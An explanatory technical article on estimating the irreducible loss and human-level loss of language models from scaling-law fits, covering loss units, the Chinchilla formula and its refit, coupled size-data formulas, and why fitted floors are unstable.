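# Estimating the irreducible loss and the human-level loss of language models from scaling fits

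## The quantities to be estimated and the units they come in

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives higher probabilities to the pieces that came next in a large body of existing writing. The model's average error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training, and it appears to approach a level above zero.

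Researchers have tried to estimate two numbers from scaling fits. The irreducible loss is the error that would remain however large the model and however much text it learned from. Many people identify it with the entropy of written language, meaning the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. The human-level loss is the error at which a model would predict or write text as well as a person does. Both numbers are hard to interpret, partly because people use the same names for different quantities and state them in different units.

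### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model predicts tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. In English, tokens average four to five characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000.

The penalty for a single prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The average penalty over a long text is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. Natural logarithms give a loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; 1 nat is about 1.443 bits. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports the loss in nats, averaged over stretches of 1,024 tokens,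 and later work on scaling mostly keeps to nats per token.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. It is the number of equally likely options the predictor is in effect choosing among. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 1.69 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4.

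When loss is converted to perplexity, the base of the exponential has to match the base of the logarithm in the loss. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) gives perplexity as 2^L in one place and exp(L) in another. Both are correct if L is in bits in the first formula and in nats in the second. Putting 1.69 nats into the first formula would give a perplexity of 3.2 instead of 5.4.

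### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues found that, when training text was plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, with each doubling multiplying the loss by about 0.95. A pure power law approaches zero as the model grows, but they acknowledged that the trend must flatten out before the loss gets there.

Later fits therefore add a constant. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and described their final losses with the formula

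L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the added loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the added loss from limited training. Both terms approach zero as N and D grow without bound, so E is the fitted floor on the loss. The constants E, A, B, α and β are all fitted to the observed losses.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, for a loss in nats per token. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, for a total loss of about 1.94. The floor, E, makes up 87% of that. More parameters and more text could reduce only the remaining 0.25 nats, the reducible loss. A model ten times larger would cut the size penalty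 by a little more than half and leave the data penalty unchanged.

### Loss as entropy plus KL divergence

The case for reading E as a fact about language rests on an identity from information theory. Fix a context, and let p(i) be the true probability that token i comes next, in the sense of how often writers would continue that way. Let q(i) be the model's probability for the same token. The expected loss is −Σ p(i) log q(i), and adding and subtracting the same quantity splits it in two:

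−Σ p(i) log q(i) = −Σ p(i) log p(i) + Σ p(i) log [p(i)/q(i)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next token. The second is the KL divergence, the extra surprise from predicting with q when the truth is p. The KL divergence is minus the sum Σ p(i) ln [q(i)/p(i)]. Since ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, that sum is at most Σ q(i) − Σ p(i), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it equals zero only when q and p agree on every token. Averaged over all contexts, the loss is the entropy of the next token given its context, plus the average KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) use this form in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*.

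Suppose that after the words "see you" writers continue with "later" 80% of the time and "soon" 20% of the time. The entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500 nats. A model that gives "later" a probability of 0.6 and "soon" 0.4 has an expected loss of −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.592 nats, so its KL divergence is 0.092 nats. A second model, with 0.95 for "later" and 0.05 for "soon", has a higher expected loss of 0.640 nats, because its loss is about 3 nats each time "soon" occurs. A model that matches the true frequencies still has an expected loss of 0.500 nats per prediction. This loss is irreducible in the strict sense, because the entropy term does not contain the model's probabilities q and so no change to the model can lower it.

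Changing the context can change the irreducible loss. Someone who had also read the previous page might know that the speaker is leaving for a year, which would make "soon" much less likely as the next word. Irreducible loss is therefore always relative to a given kind of text and a given amount of preceding text.

The identity guarantees that the loss splits into entropy and KL divergence, but a measured loss does not determine the size of each part. If we know only that the first model above has a loss of 0.592, the entropy could be anything from zero to 0.592. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) concludes that separating the two parts requires asking humans. Fitting a scaling law avoids asking humans but requires an assumption. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) equates the constant in the fit with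 the entropy and the power-law part with the KL divergence, assuming that an infinitely large model with unlimited data could reproduce the distribution exactly. The paper fits such constants for images and video. For language it reports only a pure power law and states that even the largest models of the time did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy.

### Four different numbers

Discussions of "the entropy of English" or "the limit of prediction" tend to slide between four quantities.

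The entropy rate is the average uncertainty per symbol that remains for a perfect predictor with unlimited preceding text. It is a limit, so no experiment measures it directly.

For a model with a finite context window, the relevant quantity is the entropy given a limited context. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines this as the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. It depends only on the data and never rises as n grows, so it is at or above the entropy rate for every n. The gap may be large. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of four models depends on context length and found that on web text it was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so the true entropy need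 not fall at the same pace, but the result is consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy rate of text is zero.

A reported training loss is also an average over positions. In a window of 1,024 tokens, the first token has no context and the last has 1,023 tokens, so the lowest achievable loss is the mean of the next-token entropies at all those context lengths. Hoffmann and colleagues define their floor as this mean, with context running from zero to the maximum sequence length, though they also call it the "entropy of natural text". Even a perfect fit would therefore give a limited-context entropy, which is higher than the entropy rate if longer contexts improve prediction at all.

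The fitted floor E is an estimate from curve fitting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the same formula to 240 of the training runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, reconstructed from a published plot, and got E = 1.82 instead of 1.69, although the text and its entropy were the same. The difference of 0.12 nats is small relative to 1.69, but it is about half of the 0.25 nats by which Chinchilla could still improve under the original fit.

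The human predictor loss is the loss a person would get if asked to give a probability for every possible next token. Shlegeris and colleagues define it with the usual loss formula, replacing the model's probabilities with the person's, h. Nobody can write out 50,000 probabilities at each position, so every estimate of this loss is indirect.

The identity applies to people too. A person's loss is the entropy plus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the person's beliefs. The divergence cannot be negative, so the human predictor loss is at least the entropy. A person's loss can fall below the entropy, however, if they see more of the preceding text than the entropy is conditioned on or have already read the passage, just as a model's can if its training data contained the test text.

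The human loss can be higher than the entropy even though people wrote the text. A writer has to produce only one continuation, while a predictor has to estimate how often thousands of unknown writers would choose each alternative, including rare surnames and the details of web-page boilerplate. Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at this than quite small language models, so the human KL divergence is well above zero.

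There is even less reason for the human loss to equal E, because the two come from unrelated procedures. E is also not guaranteed to be a lower bound on loss, as the true entropy is. If a fit placed E above the true entropy, a good enough predictor, human or machine, could score below E.

### Converting between units

Scaling studies mostly report losses in nats per token. Experiments with human subjects usually report bits per character, and comparisons between models with different tokenizers use bits per byte. Converting between these units requires only the base of the logarithm and the average token length.

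| From | To | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nats per token | Bits per token | Divide by ln 2 (0.693) |
| Bits per token | Bits per character | Divide by characters per token |
| Bits per token | Bits per byte | Divide by bytes per token |
| Bits per character | Bits per byte | Divide by bytes per character |

In plain English text a character almost always takes one byte, so the last two units are nearly equal. Accented letters, other alphabets and emoji take two to four bytes each in UTF-8, the usual encoding. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) chose bits per byte for *The Pile*, their collection of text, for this reason and because the unit does not depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still uses the same formula, which multiplies the loss in nats per token by the number of tokens per byte and divides by ln 2.

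Hoffmann and colleagues estimate an irreducible loss of 1.69 nats per token. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts this to 2.44 bits per token, which is 0.49 bits per character at five characters per token, or 0.61 at four.

The range comes entirely from variation in token length, which depends on both the text and the tokenizer. Gao and colleagues counted 0.293 tokens per byte with GPT-2's tokenizer, or 3.4 bytes per token, on a collection that includes computer code and mathematics. With the same tokenizer, the web pages of Kaplan and colleagues average 4.2 bytes per token (96 gigabytes of text and 22.9 billion tokens). Scheibner and colleagues report 4.79 characters per token for a newer tokenizer on another web collection. None of these ratios was measured on the text and tokenizer behind the 1.69 estimate, so giving a converted figure to three decimals would be false precision. Moving from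 five characters per token to four raises the converted floor by 25%, while the disputed values of 1.69 and 1.82 differ by only 7%.

The kind of text matters even more. Hoffmann and colleagues report Chinchilla's loss on 19 parts of the Pile, which ranges from 0.34 bits per byte on computer code to 1.11 on generated mathematics problems, with 0.67 on ordinary web pages. An entropy figure therefore means little unless we know which text it refers to.

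Mixing units can produce larger errors than any of these. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's essay on GPT-3, puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, and concludes that GPT-3 halved the loss. But the first figure is in bits, because it is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, while the second comes from a scaling formula that Henighan and colleagues list in nats per token. In nats, GPT-2's loss is ln 10, or 2.30, so the loss fell by about 25%.

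The slip affects the essay's argument. The essay asks what a further drop of about 30% might bring, given how much GPT-3 gained from a drop of 50%. The projected drop, from 1.73 to 1.24, is correct, with both figures in nats. Once the 50% figure is corrected, the two drops are about the same size, so the projected one no longer looks like a smaller advance than GPT-3's.

The same essay gives 0.7 bits per character as the human level. At four to five characters per token, that is 1.9 to 2.4 nats per token, which is above the fitted floor of 1.69 nats per token and no lower than the loss that the formula gives for Chinchilla. Comparing 0.7 directly with 1.69 would wrongly suggest that language models can never come within a factor of two of human prediction, because the two figures are in different units. Whether 0.7 is a sound estimate of human performance is a separate question.

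People want these numbers because some estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI start from a target loss, which depends on the irreducible loss and the human-level loss. For example, the research institute Epoch AI combines the loss with scaling laws to put an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could automate economically valuable work.

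## Fitting the floor to a set of training runs

The fitted floor lies below every loss in the experiments used to estimate it, so researchers have to extrapolate. They do this from a few dozen to a few hundred trained models, most of them small. They choose which models to train, which losses to include, which formula to fit and how to measure the error of the fit. Several of these choices change the estimate by more than its published error bar.

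### The first estimates

Kaplan and colleagues did not fit a floor, but they guessed at one after noticing that two of their trends could not both continue. When they chose model size and data to make the best use of compute, the loss fell as C^−0.050, where C is the training compute. When data was the only limit, the loss fell as D^−0.095, where D is the amount of training data. In their fits, the data needed for efficient training grew only as C^0.26. In terms of compute, the data trend therefore falls as about C^−0.025, half as fast as the compute trend, so at some point the compute trend predicts a lower loss than the data would allow.

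They put the crossing at roughly 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 10^4 petaflop/s-days of compute, with a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. That much compute is 8.6 × 10^23 operations, 1.5 times what Chinchilla later used. They wrote that the most obvious interpretation was that the trends break down at or before this point. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy per token.

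The paper calls its numbers highly uncertain, by an order of magnitude in either direction. A factor of ten in compute changes the loss by a factor of 10^0.05, or 12%, so the conjectured loss ranges from about 1.5 to 1.9 nats. Rounding alone can move the estimate to the edge of that range, since the rounded constants printed in the paper put the crossing near 10^5 petaflop/s-days and 1.5 nats.

The agreement with the later estimate of 1.69 looks like a coincidence, because the two groups used different text and tokenizers. The crossing also depends on data growing slowly with compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that tokens should grow roughly as C^0.5. If we use that growth rate in Kaplan's data trend and change nothing else, the trend falls as C^−0.0475. It is then almost parallel to the compute trend, and the crossing moves to an amount of compute far out of reach.

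Henighan and colleagues fitted floors directly, but only for domains other than language. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and adding a constant makes the line bend as the loss approaches that constant. Fitting the floor amounts to finding the number to subtract from every loss to make the line straight. Hoffmann and colleagues then fitted a floor for language.

### Choosing and training the runs

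To separate E from the size penalty A/N^α and the data penalty B/D^β, the fit needs runs in which N and D vary independently. Hoffmann and colleagues pooled runs from two designs. In one, they trained models of 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths spanning a factor of 16. In the other, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations and trained models of many sizes at each budget, with more tokens for the smaller models.

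Many groups use only the fixed-budget design. They fit a parabola to the losses at each budget and take the model size at its lowest point as the best. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek among the users of this method. It is simple and needs no difficult optimisation, but it does not separate E from the rest of the loss, so a study that uses it alone gives no estimate of the floor.

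A full grid of model sizes and token counts allows the complete fit, but a few runs with the largest models and the most data use most of the compute. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested a layout that keeps only two edges of the grid, with small models trained on many different amounts of data and models of many sizes trained on little data. This cut the compute by a factor of five on one data set and ten on another, but with the standard formula it raised the fitted floor on the first data set from 1.75 to 2.16. The higher figure is hard to believe because the same fit's predictions of the losses of the largest held-out runs were off by 15% on average.

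Each combination of N and D needs its own training run, because the loss partway through a longer run is higher than the model would reach if its learning rate schedule were planned for that many tokens. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers gradually reduce it during training, and the final loss is lowest when the reduction ends at about the same time as the training. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models did clearly worse when the planned schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. They criticized Kaplan and colleagues partly for using a single schedule for all their models.

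Videau and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size separately for each run, and they warn that a badly tuned grid can change how model size and data appear to interact. Even with identical settings, the loss varies between random seeds, by about 0.02 nats in Kaplan and colleagues' estimate.

The loss should be measured on text that is new to the model. Videau and colleagues used a held-out sample of their training mixture, which was 60% web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics. Hoffmann and colleagues used the training loss, smoothed over a window of ten steps. The training loss is a fair substitute if the model sees each token only once, because every batch is then new when the model predicts it.

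Researchers also have to decide which runs to leave out. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), which fits the same formula to models of chemical notation, excludes the runs with the least data for the usual reasons: their loss was still falling noticeably when training ended, and including them made the fit unstable. That left 21 points to determine five constants.

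### Where the formula comes from

Hoffmann and colleagues justify their formula by splitting the loss into three parts. The first is the entropy, which is the loss of the best possible predictor. The second is the additional loss of the best transformer with N parameters, which cannot represent that predictor exactly. The third is the further loss that remains because a single pass over D tokens does not find the best transformer of that size.

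This split is exact, but the formula also assumes that the loss from limited training depends only on D and that both penalties are power laws. Theory is only a loose guide to the exponents. Results for two-layer networks suggest an exponent of 1/2 for size, and results on optimisation suggest at most 1/2 for data. The fitted exponents were lower, at 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data.

The weak point is the assumption about D, that the same additional text lowers the loss equally for large and small models. If this assumption is wrong, the fitted values of the other constants, including E, will shift to compensate.

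### Minimising the misfit

For each run, Hoffmann and colleagues took the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. A difference of 0.01 means that the formula is off by about 1%. They then chose the constants that minimised the sum of a penalty called the Huber loss, which for a difference r is

Huber(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but in proportion to large ones, which limits the influence of runs that went badly. Under squared error, a run whose loss is 70% above the formula's prediction counts about 2,800 times as much as a run that is 1% off, compared with 56 times as much under the Huber loss with δ = 0.001.

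A δ of 0.001 corresponds to an error of 0.1%. Videau and colleagues found typical errors of about 0.6% when they fitted the formula to the Chinchilla runs, so most runs fall in the range where the penalty grows linearly with the error. The fit therefore behaves much like one that minimises absolute errors, so a few extreme runs have little effect on it.

Hoffmann and colleagues chose 10^−3 because larger values made the fit follow the small runs too closely and predict the large held-out runs poorly, while smaller values made no difference. The chemistry study tried values from 10^−2 to 10^−6 and also chose 10^−3. Videau and colleagues used 0.05, which makes the fit much closer to an ordinary squared-error fit on their data.

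The formula fitted the low-compute runs worst, and the Huber loss in effect treated them as outliers. That is sensible for predicting larger models, but the uneven fit is a reason for caution about extending the formula to infinite model size and data.

To keep A, B and E positive, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote them as exp(a), exp(b) and exp(e) and fitted the logarithm of the loss in the form

log L(N, D) = log[exp(a − α log N) + exp(b − β log D) + exp(e)]

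This expression, known as log-sum-exp, is the same formula as before, but it makes the calculation more stable by putting numbers of very different sizes on a similar scale. It also keeps the floor above zero.

They minimised the misfit with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that reduces the misfit step by step from a starting point, using the slope and an estimate of the curvature. It can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest, so they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points, with five values each for α, β and e and six each for a and b. The starting values for e correspond to floors between 0.37 and 2.72 nats. They kept the best result and checked that its starting point was not on the edge of the grid.

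Even with many starting points, the search can stop too soon. In a simulated example, Czech and colleagues found that the misfit curved 3.5 × 10^11 times more sharply in some directions than in others. The flattest directions were almost entirely changes in A and B, so an algorithm can make good progress on the exponents and satisfy its stopping rule while A and B are still far from their best values.

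Their remedy is to search only over α and β. Once those are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives these three constants exactly. In the same example, this reduced the ratio of curvatures to about 11. On simulated data without noise, the method recovered all five constants almost perfectly.

Some recent papers replace the whole procedure with the least-squares routine in SciPy, a common scientific software library. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) compares the two methods on a set of language models. Both methods fitted the training runs about equally well, with average Huber losses of 0.8 and 0.9 in units of 10^−5. On larger held-out runs grouped by compute budget, the original procedure did somewhat better, at 9.0 against 10.6. On a second held-out set, the two did almost equally well.

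The choice of misfit affects the floor more than these results suggest. Czech and colleagues fitted the same 217 Chinchilla runs in several ways. Squared error on the loss gave E = 1.905, squared error on its logarithm gave 1.893, and a version of the Huber loss gave 1.827. Squared error on the loss is the best choice if the noise is normally distributed with constant variance, and they found no strong evidence in six sets of experiments that the noise varies with compute. The Huber loss is safer if some runs went wrong for reasons the formula does not cover.

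### Refitting the Chinchilla runs

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish their losses as a table, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered them from a figure. The figure shows each run as a coloured dot. They read the model size and compute from the dot's position in the image file and the loss from its colour. The colour scale has 256 shades covering losses from 2.00 to 5.00, which limits the accuracy of the recovered losses to about 0.01 nats.

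They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs in the original study. They excluded five with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses, and repeated the original procedure on the remaining 240. The table compares their results with the original constants, which they found at higher precision in comments in the original paper's source files.

| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
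|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| α (size exponent) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β (data exponent) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |

The floors and data exponents of the two fits each differ by about four standard errors. The differences in A, B and α are not statistically significant. The refit also matches the recovered runs much better than the original fit does, with a likelihood-ratio test giving a p-value of about 10^−16 even when the more precise original constants are used.

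The main cause was a mistake in the original optimisation. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, confirmed that the team had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them up. The average and the sum have their minimum in the same place, but the average is hundreds of times smaller, and so are its improvements from one step to the next. These small improvements triggered the algorithm's stopping rule before it reached the minimum.

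Rounding caused a separate error. The paper prints β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the data penalty for a run with 10^11 tokens by 13%, from 0.30 to 0.34 nats. The rounding did not affect the estimate of E, but it made losses calculated from the printed formula too high. It also accounts for most of the visible mismatch between the printed formula and the recovered runs.

An independent check supports the refit. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter, which their two other methods had found to be roughly the best ratio for its compute budget. The refitted constants also give about 20, while the original constants give about 70.

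The two fits predict similar losses for Chinchilla itself, 1.92 nats with the precise original constants and 1.97 with the refitted ones. More scale could remove 0.23 nats of that loss under the original fit and 0.16 under the refit, a difference that matters a good deal for estimates of compute.

The early stopping also explains why the original paper reported such a narrow confidence interval. Hoffmann and colleagues gave no interval for E, but they gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for β/(α + β), the exponent that determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the original interval would have required about 600,000 runs, 2,500 times the 240 in the refit. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their interval by refitting the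 formula to random subsets of their runs. These refits also stopped early, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and looked far more certain than they were.

Reading losses from colours makes the recovered data uncertain. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, reduced this uncertainty by using a different figure from the same paper. It plots loss on an ordinary axis against model size, so they could calculate each loss from its marker's stored coordinates. They recovered 115 runs and refitted the formula. Their value for β/(α + β) was about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, close to the result of Besiroglu and colleagues.

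Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the constants of the main fit. This is consistent with Borgeaud's account, since in both cases the refits stay too close to a common starting point. Their check makes it unlikely that errors in reading the colours caused the wide interval. The check is weaker evidence about the floor because it compared results for the exponent.

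The refitted floor of 1.82 is therefore better supported than 1.69, but its standard error of 0.03 understates the total uncertainty. It reflects only how much E changes when the runs are resampled, with the same formula and the same misfit. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, E rose to 1.89, with a standard error of 0.044. The estimate of B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, so the data barely constrained it. Together with the results of Czech and colleagues, these fits put the floor between 1.82 and 1.91 for the same formula and largely the same data.

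### Formulas that couple size and data

All of these estimates assume that the size and data penalties add up. Under that assumption, going from one billion to two billion parameters lowers the loss by the same number of nats whether the models train on ten billion tokens or a trillion. Videau and colleagues tested this assumption on Farseer, another group's published grid of 404 runs. They estimated that the benefit of a larger model mostly increases with the amount of data. The additive formula was accurate in the middle of the grid but made errors of several percent at the corners, where models had very little or very much data for their size.

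Kaplan and colleagues had allowed for such an interaction in 2020. Their formula for size and data together was

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and the formula has no floor. The exponent outside the brackets, α_D, controls both the data trend and how the effect of N depends on D. A footnote in the paper mentions a version with a free exponent on the sum, but the paper does not use it because it needs an extra constant and lacks a desired mathematical property.

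Videau and colleagues combined the free exponent with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. When k is below 1, larger models gain more from additional data, as the Farseer runs suggest they do. Busbridge and colleagues had already used the same form in a 2025 study of distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, but they didn't compare it systematically with the alternatives.

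Two other variants are in use. The Farseer formula has nine constants and lets both the size of the data penalty and its exponent depend on N. In Videau and colleagues' tests, it was harder to fit than their own six-constant formula and usually predicted less well. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a version that uses the larger of the two penalties instead of their sum. Its floor is the entropy of the next token given the context, and increasing only N or only D soon stops reducing the loss. The sum of the penalties is at most twice the larger one, so the reducible loss can differ by up to a factor of two between the two versions.

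Videau and colleagues fitted the additive and the coupled formula to the same runs, using the same optimiser and measure of misfit. SK-Grid is their own set of 134 runs, and Farseer-code is a set of training runs on computer code.

| Data set | Floor, additive formula | Floor, coupled formula | Fitted k |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK-Grid | 1.75 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| Farseer | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Farseer-code | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
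| Chinchilla runs | 1.91 | 1.85 | 0.77 |

Floors in different rows are not comparable, because the text and tokenizers differ and the unit of the Farseer losses is unclear. Within each row, the coupled formula gives the lower floor. On SK-Grid it is lower by 0.61 nats, about five times the difference that the replication revealed between the two Chinchilla fits.

There are good reasons to prefer the coupled formula on SK-Grid. Videau and colleagues held out three runs with larger models and more data than the others. The additive formula missed their losses by 5.2% on average and the coupled formula by 0.7%. A 5% error on a loss of 2 nats is 0.1 nats, which is large for a formula meant to estimate a floor.

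But better predictions do not show that 1.14 is the entropy of that text. Videau and colleagues explicitly decline to interpret the near-zero floor on Farseer as a sign that the loss can fall to zero. None of their runs were large enough for the loss to level off, and over the range they covered, a slowly falling term can take the place of a constant in the fit.

They also tried fitting the other constants without the floor, E. Subtracting one run's loss from another's cancels E, so they fitted those constants to the differences between many pairs of runs in which one had more parameters and more data than the other. They then set E to the median of the loss that the fitted terms left unexplained in each run. For the additive formula, this reduced the error on the largest held-out runs from 5.2% to 3.7% on SK-Grid and from 2.5% to 0.8% on Farseer. A poorly determined floor therefore seems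 to have caused part of the additive formula's error, though most of the error on SK-Grid remained.

The choice is harder on the Chinchilla runs, where the coupled formula predicted runs with more data slightly better (0.51% error against 0.63%) and runs with larger models slightly worse (1.28% against 1.16%). These differences are too small to decide between a floor of 1.85 and one of 1.91. Hoffmann and colleagues also tuned their models differently from those in the SK-Grid runs. Videau and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why the interaction between size and data looks so much weaker in the Chinchilla runs.

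## Why equally good fits give different floors

The refitted Chinchilla floor is estimated from 240 runs, yet changing the formula or the measure of misfit moves it by more than its standard error. An example with three runs is enough to show why, and is small enough to work out the floor by hand.

### A floor from three losses

Suppose someone trains three models at evenly spaced steps on a logarithmic scale of compute, for example with 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations. If the loss is a floor plus a power law, each step multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, r. It follows that (L1 − E)(L3 − E) = (L2 − E)², and solving for E gives

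E = (L1·L3 − L2²) / (L1 + L3 − 2·L2)

If the three losses are 2.30, 2.20 and 2.12 nats, the numerator is 2.30 × 2.12 − 2.20² = 0.036 and the denominator is 2.30 + 2.12 − 2 × 2.20 = 0.02, so the floor is 1.80 nats. Subtracting the floor leaves reducible losses of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.32 nats. Each is 0.8 times the one before, so r is 0.8.

Kaplan and colleagues thought a change of random seed could shift the loss by twice as much as 0.01 nats, but an error of 0.01 in the last loss is enough to change the floor substantially. The floor is 1.97 if the last loss is measured as 2.13, and 1.30 if it is measured as 2.11. At 2.104 the floor is about zero, and at 2.10 the loss falls by the same amount at each step, so no floor fits.

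The estimate is sensitive to small errors because its denominator is the difference between the first drop in loss, 0.10, and the second, 0.08. This difference of 0.02 measures how much the improvement is slowing down, and an error of 0.01 changes it by half.

Losses of 2.60, 2.20 and 2.00 also give a floor of 1.80, but here r is 0.5. The same errors in the last loss move the floor only to 1.84 or 1.76. The formula multiplies a small error in the last loss by 1/(1 − r)², which is 25 in the first example and 4 in the second.

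Reducible loss fell by 36% from the smallest to the largest of the first three runs, and by 75% across the second three. The data determine the floor precisely only once much of the reducible loss has gone. This requires a wide range of compute, because loss falls slowly. If tenfold steps give r = 0.8, reaching r = 0.5 takes steps of about 1,300-fold, so the largest of the three runs needs more than a million times the compute of the smallest.

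The Chinchilla runs fall between the two examples, closer to the second. Their nine fixed budgets span a factor of 500. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the best reducible loss at each budget falls roughly as C^−0.18. Half of the budget span (on a logarithmic scale) therefore gives r = 0.57, and an error at the largest budgets shifts the floor by about 5.5 times as much. Having hundreds of runs averages out random noise, but not an error that the largest runs share, such as one caused by a learning rate that suits small models better than large ones. A shared error of 0.01 nats at the largest budgets would move the floor by about 0.05, which is more than the refit's standard error of 0.03.

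### The valley of near-equal fits

With more than three runs, no curve passes through every point, but many pass close to all of them. The constants that define these curves lie along a narrow valley of low fitting error.

Let E be the floor, α the exponent, and R the reducible loss at the middle of the compute range. At that point, the curve of loss against the logarithm of compute has a height of E + R, a downward slope of αR and a curvature of α²R. Runs fix the height very well and the slope fairly well, but the curvature is small and noise easily hides it. If the data fixed only the height and the slope, every floor below the measured losses would be possible, provided that R and α changed with it. A lower floor needs a larger R to keep the height the same, and a larger R needs a smaller α, and so a slower decline toward the floor, to keep the slope the same.

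The valley is curved because the product αR stays fixed along it, and this makes it hard for an optimiser to follow. The coefficient A changes even more than the other constants because it equals R multiplied by compute to the power α. At 10^20 operations, lowering α by 0.05 divides that factor by ten.

To measure how flat the valley is in the two examples, we can hold the floor at a chosen value and adjust the other two constants. We subtract the floor from each loss, fit a straight line to the logarithms of the remainders, and check how far the resulting curve is from each of the three losses. In the second example, a floor of 1.9 leaves remainders of 0.700, 0.300 and 0.100. The fit gives 0.730, 0.276 and 0.104, so the largest error is 0.030.

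| Floor held at | Largest miss, losses 2.30, 2.20, 2.12 | Largest miss, losses 2.60, 2.20, 2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.053 |
| 1.0 | 0.004 | 0.043 |
| 1.5 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| 1.7 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.002 | 0.030 |

In the first example, a curve with any floor from 0 to 1.9 fits the data to within about 0.005 nats, a quarter of the variation between seeds. In the second, a curve with a floor of zero is off by ten times as much.

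The table also shows why a straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence that the subtracted floor is right. In the first example, subtracting either 1.7 or 1.9 leaves remainders that look straight, but the line is about 1.7 times as steep with 1.9. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) similarly argues that fitting a line to the reducible loss requires an extremely accurate E, especially for the largest runs, and that such an estimate is usually unavailable before fitting the full curve.

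That paper also shows the trade-off in real data, using six Pythia language models that were all trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. Leaving out the constant changed the fitted exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. These runs can therefore rule out a floor of zero. But the constant in such a fit is E plus whatever penalty remains from training on 300 billion tokens. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, that penalty would be 0.13 nats, so anyone who treats the constant from a fit in model size alone as the entropy of the text would overestimate the entropy by that much.

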